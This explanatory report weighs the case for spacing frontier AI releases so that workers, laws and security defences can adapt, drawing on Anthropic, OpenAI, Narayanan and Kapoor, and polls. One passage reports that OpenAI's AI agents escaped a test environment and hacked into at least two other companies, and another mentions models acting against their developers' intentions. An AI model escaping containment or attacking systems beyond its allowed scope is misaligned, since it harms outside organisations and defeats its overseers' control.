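# Societal adaptation time as a reason for spacing frontier AI releases

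## What spacing releases means, and what society is supposed to do with the time

Some AI researchers, company employees and policy writers think frontier models should reach the public at intervals, so that workers, schools, laws and security defences have time to adapt to one level of capability before the next arrives. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The release interval is the time between the public release of one frontier model and the next.

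Software security in the spring of 2026 is an example of the problem they have in mind. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had trained Claude Mythos, which was much better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software. An attacker with such a model could find holes that the organisations responsible for the software had not yet repaired. Fortune (2026) reported that the company at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. In April it gave Mythos only to selected partners, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the partners included Apple and NVIDIA, and that the aim was to let them harden their software against AI cyberattacks. The project also prompted the White House to rethink its policy on AI regulation. Anthropic released a version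 for the general public, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. This gave the partners a head start of about two months, during which other organisations knew about the model but could not use it.

### From training to wide availability

A frontier model usually exists for some time before most people can use it. Its developer starts with pretraining, a long computation in which the model learns from a very large body of data, then trains it further to shape its behavior. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Staff can test or use a checkpoint before training ends, so the date a model is finished depends partly on how "finished" is defined.

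The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff write code with the model and may use it for AI research, including research on its successor. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Mythos entered internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the public learned of it in March through a data leak. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average more capable than its public ones from late February to late September. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, explains that even before release, staff can misuse a model, the model can act against its developer's intentions, and a thief can steal its parameters.

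Some models then go through staged access, in which selected users, such as security defenders, get the model before everyone else, as happened in Project Glasswing. General release follows, and it takes more work than one might expect. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, says this work includes filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and public relations work, and extra training for everyday tasks that the company's own researchers do not need.

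A general release can give the public less than the developer has. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is restricted to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A general release can also be reversed. The US government placed export controls on Fable, and Brinton's calculation has to allow for a period when the model was rolled back.

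Later still, comparable capability becomes cheap or arrives in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to better algorithms and hardware, which make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams that have a model's parameters can also remove its safeguards cheaply. A company that holds back its own model therefore has limited control over when someone else offers an equivalent without safeguards.

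### What a rule can delay

Rules for spacing can act at three points in this sequence. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that a mandatory wait could block a model's release to outsiders, its use inside the company, or the training of the next model. These correspond roughly to three kinds of delay. A release hold temporarily keeps a finished model from general release. During a waiting period, which follows training, the developer may not use a new model to improve future models. A training delay postpones the start of training for the next model.

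| Kind of delay | What stops | What can go on meanwhile | When the public meets a new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold | General release of a finished model | Internal use, staged access, research with the model, training of its successor | Later, by the length of the hold |
| Waiting period | Use of the new model to improve future models | General release of the new model, research with older models | No change for the new model; later models may slip |
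| Training delay | The start of the successor's training | Release and use of existing models | No change for existing models; the successor probably slips |

Only the release hold directly changes when the public encounters an existing capability. The other two affect models that nobody has built yet.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic had all three kinds of delay in force at once. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (the filters that catch harmful requests) improved, had adopted a short waiting period, and had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. These delays are easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the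 six-week delay to the public release of the latest model, but it was the pretraining of the next one that was delayed by six weeks. The difference matters to a bank's security team because a few people already have the new capability during a release hold, whereas the next capability does not exist yet during a training delay.

A waiting period can restrict a developer's own use of a model without delaying its public release. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wants companies to release each model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor, so that the public could use the model while the company's researchers could not. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) likewise distinguishes lags that bind only the developer's internal use from "uniform" lags that also cover outside users. A headline about a "60-day wait" could refer to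 either kind, but only a uniform lag would delay the public's first contact with the model.

Pacing, a broader term, means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capability without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A release hold on its own is not pacing, because the developer can keep building better models during the hold.

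### Diffusion and adaptation

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through use by people, firms and public bodies. Societal adaptation, in a definition that closely follows Bernardi and colleagues, means changes outside the model that reduce the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability. This definition holds both the capability and its spread fixed, so a fall in harm doesn't count as adaptation if it happens because fewer people have a tool or because its developer made it weaker.

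Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain from AI development to harm. A developer builds a capability, users gain access to it, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Spacing releases affects the early steps by changing which capabilities exist or who can get them, while adaptation affects the later steps.

Their running example is a criminal who uses an AI model to write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A firm can defend itself without any change to the model. It can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the messages, and let very few employees open the most sensitive files. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less.

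Wide use of a tool is a poor sign that a society has adapted to it. In the United Kingdom, the number of road collisions involving pedestrians rose and, much later, fell, and cars were in wide use both before and after the peak. The fall came partly because pedestrians grew more careful, but Bernardi and colleagues also credit speed limits and road safety campaigns, which people had to design, pay for and enforce. Counting cars during the rise would have shown that the country was taking up the technology quickly, but little about how well it was coping. Similarly, figures on how many people or firms use AI measure its diffusion, not how well society is adapting to it.

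Society can also adapt before a capability arrives. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they anticipated AI tools that find software weaknesses. This matters for spacing because a release hold is most useful to people who can prepare for a capability before they have it.

The paper describes a cycle for society to work through in that time. People identify a risk and trace how it would lead to harm. They find possible responses and judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Then they put the responses in place and check that they work. For an attack on critical infrastructure, the responses might include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. For elections, they might include tools for checking where a video came from and, in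 extreme cases, a way to rerun the vote. For people who lose their jobs, they might include financial compensation.

The last part of the cycle can be the slowest because it depends on public understanding, on institutions with money and staff, and sometimes on agreement between countries. If nobody does this work during an interval, the interval delays the harm without reducing it.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. But they present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI models, and they argue that it is needed partly because such limits will become less feasible as more organisations learn to build advanced systems.

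### Four reasons for wanting an interval

Adaptation is only one reason for wanting more time between models, and most of the current proposals lean on others.

The adaptation argument for spacing releases is that institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, includes personal comments that raise the same concern. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, writes that AI may progress "far more quickly than societies and states can adapt", and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, writes that society might not be ready for the present rate. The joint text mentions buying time to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight, but the danger it describes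 is that capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and its request concerns tools for pacing automated AI development.

A second reason to space releases is to allow time to test a model and add safeguards. annawang's proposal would require a minimum number of days to pass before staff may use a new model for anything beyond safety testing. The case for a longer wait in future is that more capable models may have faults that short tests miss, such as faults that appear only in long tasks or when many copies of a model work together. Because this time is for preparing the model, a school or a court could be no better prepared when the wait ends.

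Others want time for alignment research, the effort to make AI models reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. They disagree about how hard a scientific problem is, and neither estimate covers how fast a labour market or a legislature adjusts. Amodei mentions more time for public deliberation, which is closer to the adaptation reason, as a further benefit of pacing.

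The remaining reason is to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) gives this as the purpose of Anthropic's waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of such a wait to a "control rod", the device that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The other three reasons all depend on someone finishing a piece of work, but this one applies even if nobody uses the time.

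One can usually tell the reasons for spacing releases apart by what would end the interval. An interval for testing would end when the model passed a set of tests, whereas an interval for adaptation would end when, for example, enough software had been patched or a new law was in force, neither of which the developer controls.

A single delay can serve more than one purpose, as the Mythos delay did. It gave Apple, NVIDIA and the other partners a head start to adapt, but Anthropic had made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. The head start therefore ended when Anthropic judged its filters ready, whether or not the partners had finished their repairs.

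Anyone who wants to base a rule on adaptation needs to know how long workers, schools, legislatures and security teams take to adjust, be it weeks or decades. They also need to know whether these groups adjust while a company holds a model back or only once people can use it. Another question is whether people who propose specific intervals, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for a waiting period, derived them from adaptation times or from something else.

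## The case for giving society time between capability levels

Most people who ask for time to adapt do so in a sentence or two. At its strongest, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adaptation has a limited speed. Workers need time to learn a new trade, legislatures to pass laws and security teams to repair software, and extra money or urgency speeds this up only so far.
2. Frontier capability now rises faster than society adapts to it.
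3. Changes that society has not yet absorbed pile up and make one another worse.
4. Developers do not bear most of the resulting costs, so they release new models sooner than would be best for everyone.
5. Therefore, if new levels of capability arrived more slowly, the total harm would be smaller.

Suppose a new AI capability arrives at the start of every year, and a legislature needs two years to pass a law on each and can work on only one at a time. The first capability goes without a law for two years, the second for three and the third for four. After six years, the legislature has passed laws on only three of the six. If a capability arrived every two years instead, each would have a law by the time the next arrived.

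A single delay does much less. If the legislature gets one extra six-month gap and yearly arrivals then resume, the backlog grows again at the old rate. The argument is therefore stronger for a lasting slowdown than for a one-off delay, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run.

The example also exaggerates the problem, because schools, courts and security teams can work at the same time, and one law may cover several levels of capability. For instance, a rule that makes developers pay for damage need not change with every model.

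### Which parts are matters of fact

How fast society adapts, how fast capabilities advance, and how changes that society has not yet absorbed affect one another are all empirical questions, though the answers are hard to measure. Who bears the harm is also an empirical question. Whether developers release models too early is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how much weight one gives to the people who would benefit from an earlier release.

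There is good evidence that adaptation can be slow. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the damage it does, so knowing about a danger isn't enough to make society act quickly.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, makes the case as it applies to workers. Farm machinery first made workers more productive and later replaced most of them, and people moved to other jobs. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits. Amodei doubts that the transition to AI will go as well, for four reasons. AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did. In two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. AI also covers many kinds of mental work at once. It seems to displace people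 by level of ability more than by trade, which retraining can't easily fix. Finally, developers soon train away each model's weaknesses, so people don't keep the remaining tasks for long.

Longer intervals between releases would slow the rate of change and let the tasks still left to people last longer, but they would do little to limit how many professions AI disrupts at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so someone who loses one could move to another, unless AI disrupts all three together. A new general-purpose model can improve at all three, so longer intervals would not make the disruption arrive one profession at a time.

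Amodei also accepts that speed alone would not prevent labour markets from eventually recovering, but says it would make the transition unusually painful. If he is right, a slower arrival would mainly reduce harm during the transition, and where workers end up would depend on other factors.

The pace of capability is hard to compare with the pace of adaptation, because people mostly adapt to the AI in use around them, and use lags behind the frontier. In January, Amodei thought AI more capable than anyone might be only one or two years away. He gave a longer range, one to five years, for the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, because some firms would take years to adopt the technology. Slow diffusion may therefore already give workers some of the time that supporters of spacing releases want. Amodei says it will "merely buy us time", and perhaps not much, because businesses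 are adopting AI faster than any previous technology and start-ups may displace those that lag.

Software security is a stronger case for the premise, because a single criminal with access to a model can do damage without waiting for the economy to adopt it.

The claim that unabsorbed changes pile up and interact has the least evidence. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some harms are hard to undo once they have gone far enough. For example, major labour market disruption could cause mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to manage than the early stages of automation. Amodei similarly fears that job losses could leave society facing the other dangers of AI amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. These predictions are reasonable, but neither work measures how strong such effects would be. Adapting to one change can also make the next one easier. A hospital that installs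 backup systems because of one kind of cyberattack is better protected against others.

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, rather than the model's developer. Competition adds to the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

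However, developers do not capture all the benefits of their models either. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and such a patient's family would gain far more from an earlier cure than any AI company would earn from it. To show that models arrive too early, one has to show that the harms of speed that developers do not bear exceed the benefits they do not capture. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

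### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort the things society could do with extra time into three kinds, based on where they act in the causal chain from a capability to the damage it causes. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI more difficult or costly. Defence makes the harmful use less likely to succeed if someone still attempts it. Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds.

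One example is election manipulation. Someone uses AI to make a video that impersonates a candidate, perhaps with versions tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false about the candidate or about when and where to vote. The wider damage is that the result no longer reflects what voters want and people lose trust in elections. Convincing fakes also let a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

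To help avoid this, governments can make election interference a crime, within the limits of free speech, and social media companies can ask for proof that a human is opening each account. Defences include campaigns that teach people to assess what they see, software that detects AI-generated material so that platforms can label or remove it, and provenance records, which document where a photo or video came from and how it was edited. If voters are misled anyway, an impartial investigation can help restore trust. In extreme cases a government can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

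These measures need very different amounts of time. A platform could start labelling videos fairly quickly. Provenance records are less useful until many companies support them in their cameras, editing programs and platforms. A country whose law already allows an election to be rerun has that remedy ready before any new model appears.

If a developer delayed the public release of a new video model until after an election, that election would be safer even if nobody had prepared, but the next election would face the same threat.

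If election officials followed the paper's cycle of identifying a risk, choosing responses and putting them into practice, they would first find out what new models can do. Reports on how much computing power a developer is using can hint at a model's capabilities before it exists, and tests before release can show how persuasive its messages are. Data on how people use the model and reports of incidents come later.

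The officials would then compare possible responses and their side effects. For example, teaching voters to doubt every video might add to the liar's dividend, in which case provenance records for genuine footage could be the better choice. After putting a response in place, they would check whether it worked and repeat the process for any remaining risk.

A release hold mostly helps with the early part of this cycle, because some of the information does not exist until people use the model. Staged access can provide some of that information sooner, since the developer can watch how a limited group uses the model.

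Bernardi and colleagues define a society's resilience as its capacity to adapt, or how well it can keep carrying out this cycle. Poor coordination between countries can weaken it. They cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test frontier models, which by 2024 had not received access to such models before release. One reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes elsewhere.

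How much time society needs between releases depends partly on its resilience, which affects how fast it can adapt. If a country gave its election authority more staff and set up a good system for reporting incidents, it might adapt to each model faster and need a shorter interval before the next. Governments can therefore try to help society keep up with AI by speeding up adaptation as well as by slowing down AI.

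Bernardi and colleagues mainly want society to adapt to AI. Staged release is one of their nine recommendations, but they do not argue for a general delay between capability levels. They treat adaptation as a complement to prevention, as in climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that 27% of climate finance went to adaptation.

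### Who asks for time, and what they want it for

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has come close to stating the adaptation argument directly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Altman later said developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". In security engineering, to "harden" a system is to make it more difficult to attack, so he may have been thinking more of cyberattacks than of jobs or schools.

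The employee statement published that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, is more cautious. Its signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes them as asking for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

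The signatories had different reasons for supporting the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate as automated research speeds up. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This could help with the competition problem, since a company is more likely to slow down if it knows that its rivals also see a need to. Schulman also wants companies to voluntarily begin designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved. His comment does not mention workers, schools or any other part of society that might need time.

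Some comments in *Pacing the Frontier* support giving society time to adapt. Stephanie Chan of Google wants states and societies to have time to "thoughtfully prepare and adapt". Shantanu Jain of OpenAI points out that people have been building laws and institutions to govern human intelligence for longer than anyone can remember, and Jain would like the option to spend "any time at all" doing the same for AI. Jain adds that individual companies and countries gain from going as fast as they can, even if humanity would be better off if the future did "not arrive all at once". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks the pace of AI makes it hard for society to keep up, but does not consider the current pace of capability development dangerous yet.

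Amodei's position changed during the year. In his January essay, he says that people and labour markets adjust slowly, but he does not conclude that models should arrive more slowly. He proposes better data on job losses, help for companies to reassign staff, more philanthropy and progressive taxation. He describes these as ways to "buy time", meaning time for workers to get through the transition while the models keep improving. He also calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies, or authoritarian countries, would carry on.

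By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. He still thought the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time, and his main answer is alignment research. He discusses society's role in one sentence, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing".

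Deliberation is part of adaptation, since a country has to decide what it wants before it can pass a law. But the sentence leaves out who would deliberate, what they would decide and how long it would take, so it is weak support for any particular interval.

### What polls can tell us

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

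People who say AI is developing too fast may have very different concerns. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. More time could help him find other work. Others worry that AI will escape human control, which more time for retraining workers would not prevent. A woman in New Mexico feared that AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but said the speed "doesn't really bother me".

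The answers also don't seem to follow the pace of AI very closely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. But even in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an annual trust survey by the communications firm Edelman (2020) found that 61% of respondents internationally thought technology in general was changing too fast. A majority might well say the same if frontier models arrived half as often.

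People can be uneasy about AI and still use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about one in four adults now use chatbots daily, although more people expect AI to affect them badly than well. Neither use nor worry is a good measure of adaptation. Better measures would include how many displaced workers had found comparable jobs and how quickly organisations were repairing weaknesses in their software.

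Surprise might be a sign that people lacked time to prepare. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who underestimate the speed of a change are likely to start preparing late, although the poll did not ask whether respondents had prepared.

Polls are more useful as evidence of what the public would support. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. This agreement could make it easier to pass laws between releases. But Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government's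 ability to regulate AI properly. If those voters are right, extra time alone would not produce good laws.

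## The case that mandated intervals are unnecessary or slow adaptation down

Some people who worry about how society will adapt to AI still doubt that rules should space out releases. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that people adapt to AI mainly by using it, so delaying a model also delays that adaptation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt anyway, because a new technology takes decades to become part of ordinary life, however fast the models improve.

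### Learning from each release

The first view goes back to OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to prepare for a system nobody has used. It therefore wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one. People would see for themselves what the systems did well and badly, and could then adapt the economy, write regulations and decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low. If a very powerful system arrived all at once, society might have only one chance to get things right.

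OpenAI calls this strategy iterative deployment. It implies that a mandatory interval could backfire. Suppose a developer's best model improves by the same amount every month. If the developer releases monthly, the public adapts to one month of improvement at a time. If a rule allows only one release a year and training continues as before, the public gets twelve months of improvement at once. Society has the same model at the end of the year either way, but under the rule it has had no practice with the intermediate models.

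This objection applies much more to a release hold than to pacing, because slower training leaves less improvement to absorb. In its 2023 document, OpenAI left room for pacing by suggesting that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. It also wrote that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt", even if alignment did not require it.

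OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the strategy through a change in how the company expected AI to progress. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It thought existing systems could teach little about that leap, so it treated them with extra caution as practice. The document's example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. By 2025, the company instead expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and it believed that experience with each one was the best preparation for the next.

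Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder, he says the gradual release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. If he is right, short holds can be part of learning from releases, since a developer can release a weaker version, watch what happens, and then release the stronger one.

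OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on time in 2026. In April, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He still called the early worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he extended iterative deployment to cover resilience, which includes quickly using new models to secure open-source software. He also expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". Neither text gives a figure for how long society needs at each level.

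At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman's explanation that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". The limits are meant to keep people in control rather than to give society time to adapt, but tying them to human ability would still delay more capable AI until people catch up. OpenAI now seems to favour gradual release as its normal practice and a coordinated slowdown as an exception.

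### When learning by use works

Iterative deployment depends on small steps between models, on harms that show up quickly, and on mistakes that people can undo.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the steady growth in models' usefulness was an advantage for safety. But steady growth in ability can make models suddenly more dangerous. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model can do nine, it is of limited use to a criminal who can't do the tenth, but a slightly better model can carry out the whole attack.

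OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a threshold of this sort. In September 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical, which requires stronger safeguards.

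Experience with chatbots suggests that use reveals harms that planning misses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the mental harm that overly agreeable chatbots did to some users, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. A government that had spent a long interval preparing only for election manipulation would have been unprepared for the harm that chatbots did.

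However, some harms appear only after the next model has been released. If a new model comes out every two months and a harm takes two years to become noticeable, developers will have released a dozen more models before anyone notices the harm from the first. Society then learns very little about each model from frequent releases.

Whether people can undo a mistake depends partly on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI became more careful about sharing models between 2023, when it listed open-sourcing as one way to promote the use of AI, and 2025, when it wanted anyone sharing a model's parameters to consider how a malicious user could modify it. Some mistakes are permanent whoever runs the model. Altman gives the example of a model that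 makes it easier to create a new pathogen, and withdrawing that model after an outbreak would not stop the disease.

OpenAI accepts that some models may be too risky for general release. The alternatives it described in 2025 include testing a model in controlled settings, limiting it to trusted users, and releasing tools the model developed rather than the model itself. The case against mandated intervals is therefore strong for routine updates but weak for a model that can do something very dangerous for the first time.

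The evidence that the strategy has worked comes mostly from OpenAI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports Altman's claim that the company has made more safety progress than critics expected because it shipped its models to real users. OpenAI earns money from releases, and no similar company has released models rarely enough to serve as a comparison. Examining what people did during actual holds, such as the two months when only Anthropic's partners had Mythos, would be a more direct test.

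### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes an argument that does not depend on small steps. By "normal" it means that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. It argues that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people use AI, so how fast researchers improve models matters less than how fast people change what they do.

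They therefore separate progress in methods, in applications and in adoption. A method is a general technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product that uses it. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the product. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, splits the last part in two and lists what slows each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
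|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of whether a tool helps people do their work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn the tool, safety concerns |
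| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

"Adaptation" in this table means the changes a society makes to get the full benefit of a technology, whether or not they reduce harm. A hospital that reorganises its wards around AI has adapted in Narayanan's sense, but it may be no better protected against a cyberattack.

Safety is one reason the later stages are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that tests do not catch. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds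 of cases in hospitals. The tool's predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

More computing power does not always speed up learning through practice. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill someone. Much of what an organisation's staff know is also not written down, so a model may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

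Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving. In the 2025 guide, they write that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor should a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it. The remarkable mathematical results of 2026 are therefore not evidence against their forecast, though a rapid reorganisation of hospitals, law firms and public offices would be.

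### What earlier technologies suggest

Their main historical example is the economist Paul David's study of electric power in factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who switched to it saw no great gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to work out these changes by experiment.

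This is good evidence that the benefits of a general-purpose technology can take decades to arrive, but weaker evidence that the harms are as slow. A badly wired factory could burn down in its first week with electricity, long before anyone redesigned the production line.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. They measured how long a technology takes to reach a country, and chatbots reached much of the world almost at once. People who already have a technology may still take decades to learn to organise their work around it, which is the part of the process David studied.

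### How far AI has spread

Recent figures mostly fit a gradual spread of AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites US Census Bureau survey results showing that a quarter of businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

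The gap between the two Gallup figures illustrates a point that Narayanan and Kapoor made with older data. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, a faster uptake than that of personal computers. But personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free, and most people used generative AI rarely. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an estimate that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. By September 2026, about 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to it-daily's *Growing resistance*. The two surveys may not have asked the same question, but the number of users does not seem to have grown sharply.

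The availability of an AI model can be a very poor indicator of how many people use it. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

That figure also counts against OpenAI's argument. If people learn about AI by using it, they learned little about the most capable models in ChatGPT during the first year. Releasing several such models in quick succession would not have taught them much more. Iterative deployment can prepare society only as fast as people start using each new capability.

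The adoption figures may also understate the speed of change. Averages hide large differences between industries, and in the Census Bureau's survey more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Hours of human use miss some of what AI does, because an agent can work for a long time on a task that took someone a minute to assign.

Use of AI can also jump when a product improves. In August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically between quick and thinking models, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this dramatically raised the use of thinking models. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". A better product could quickly close part of that gap without a new frontier model, and a rule about release intervals would not prevent that.

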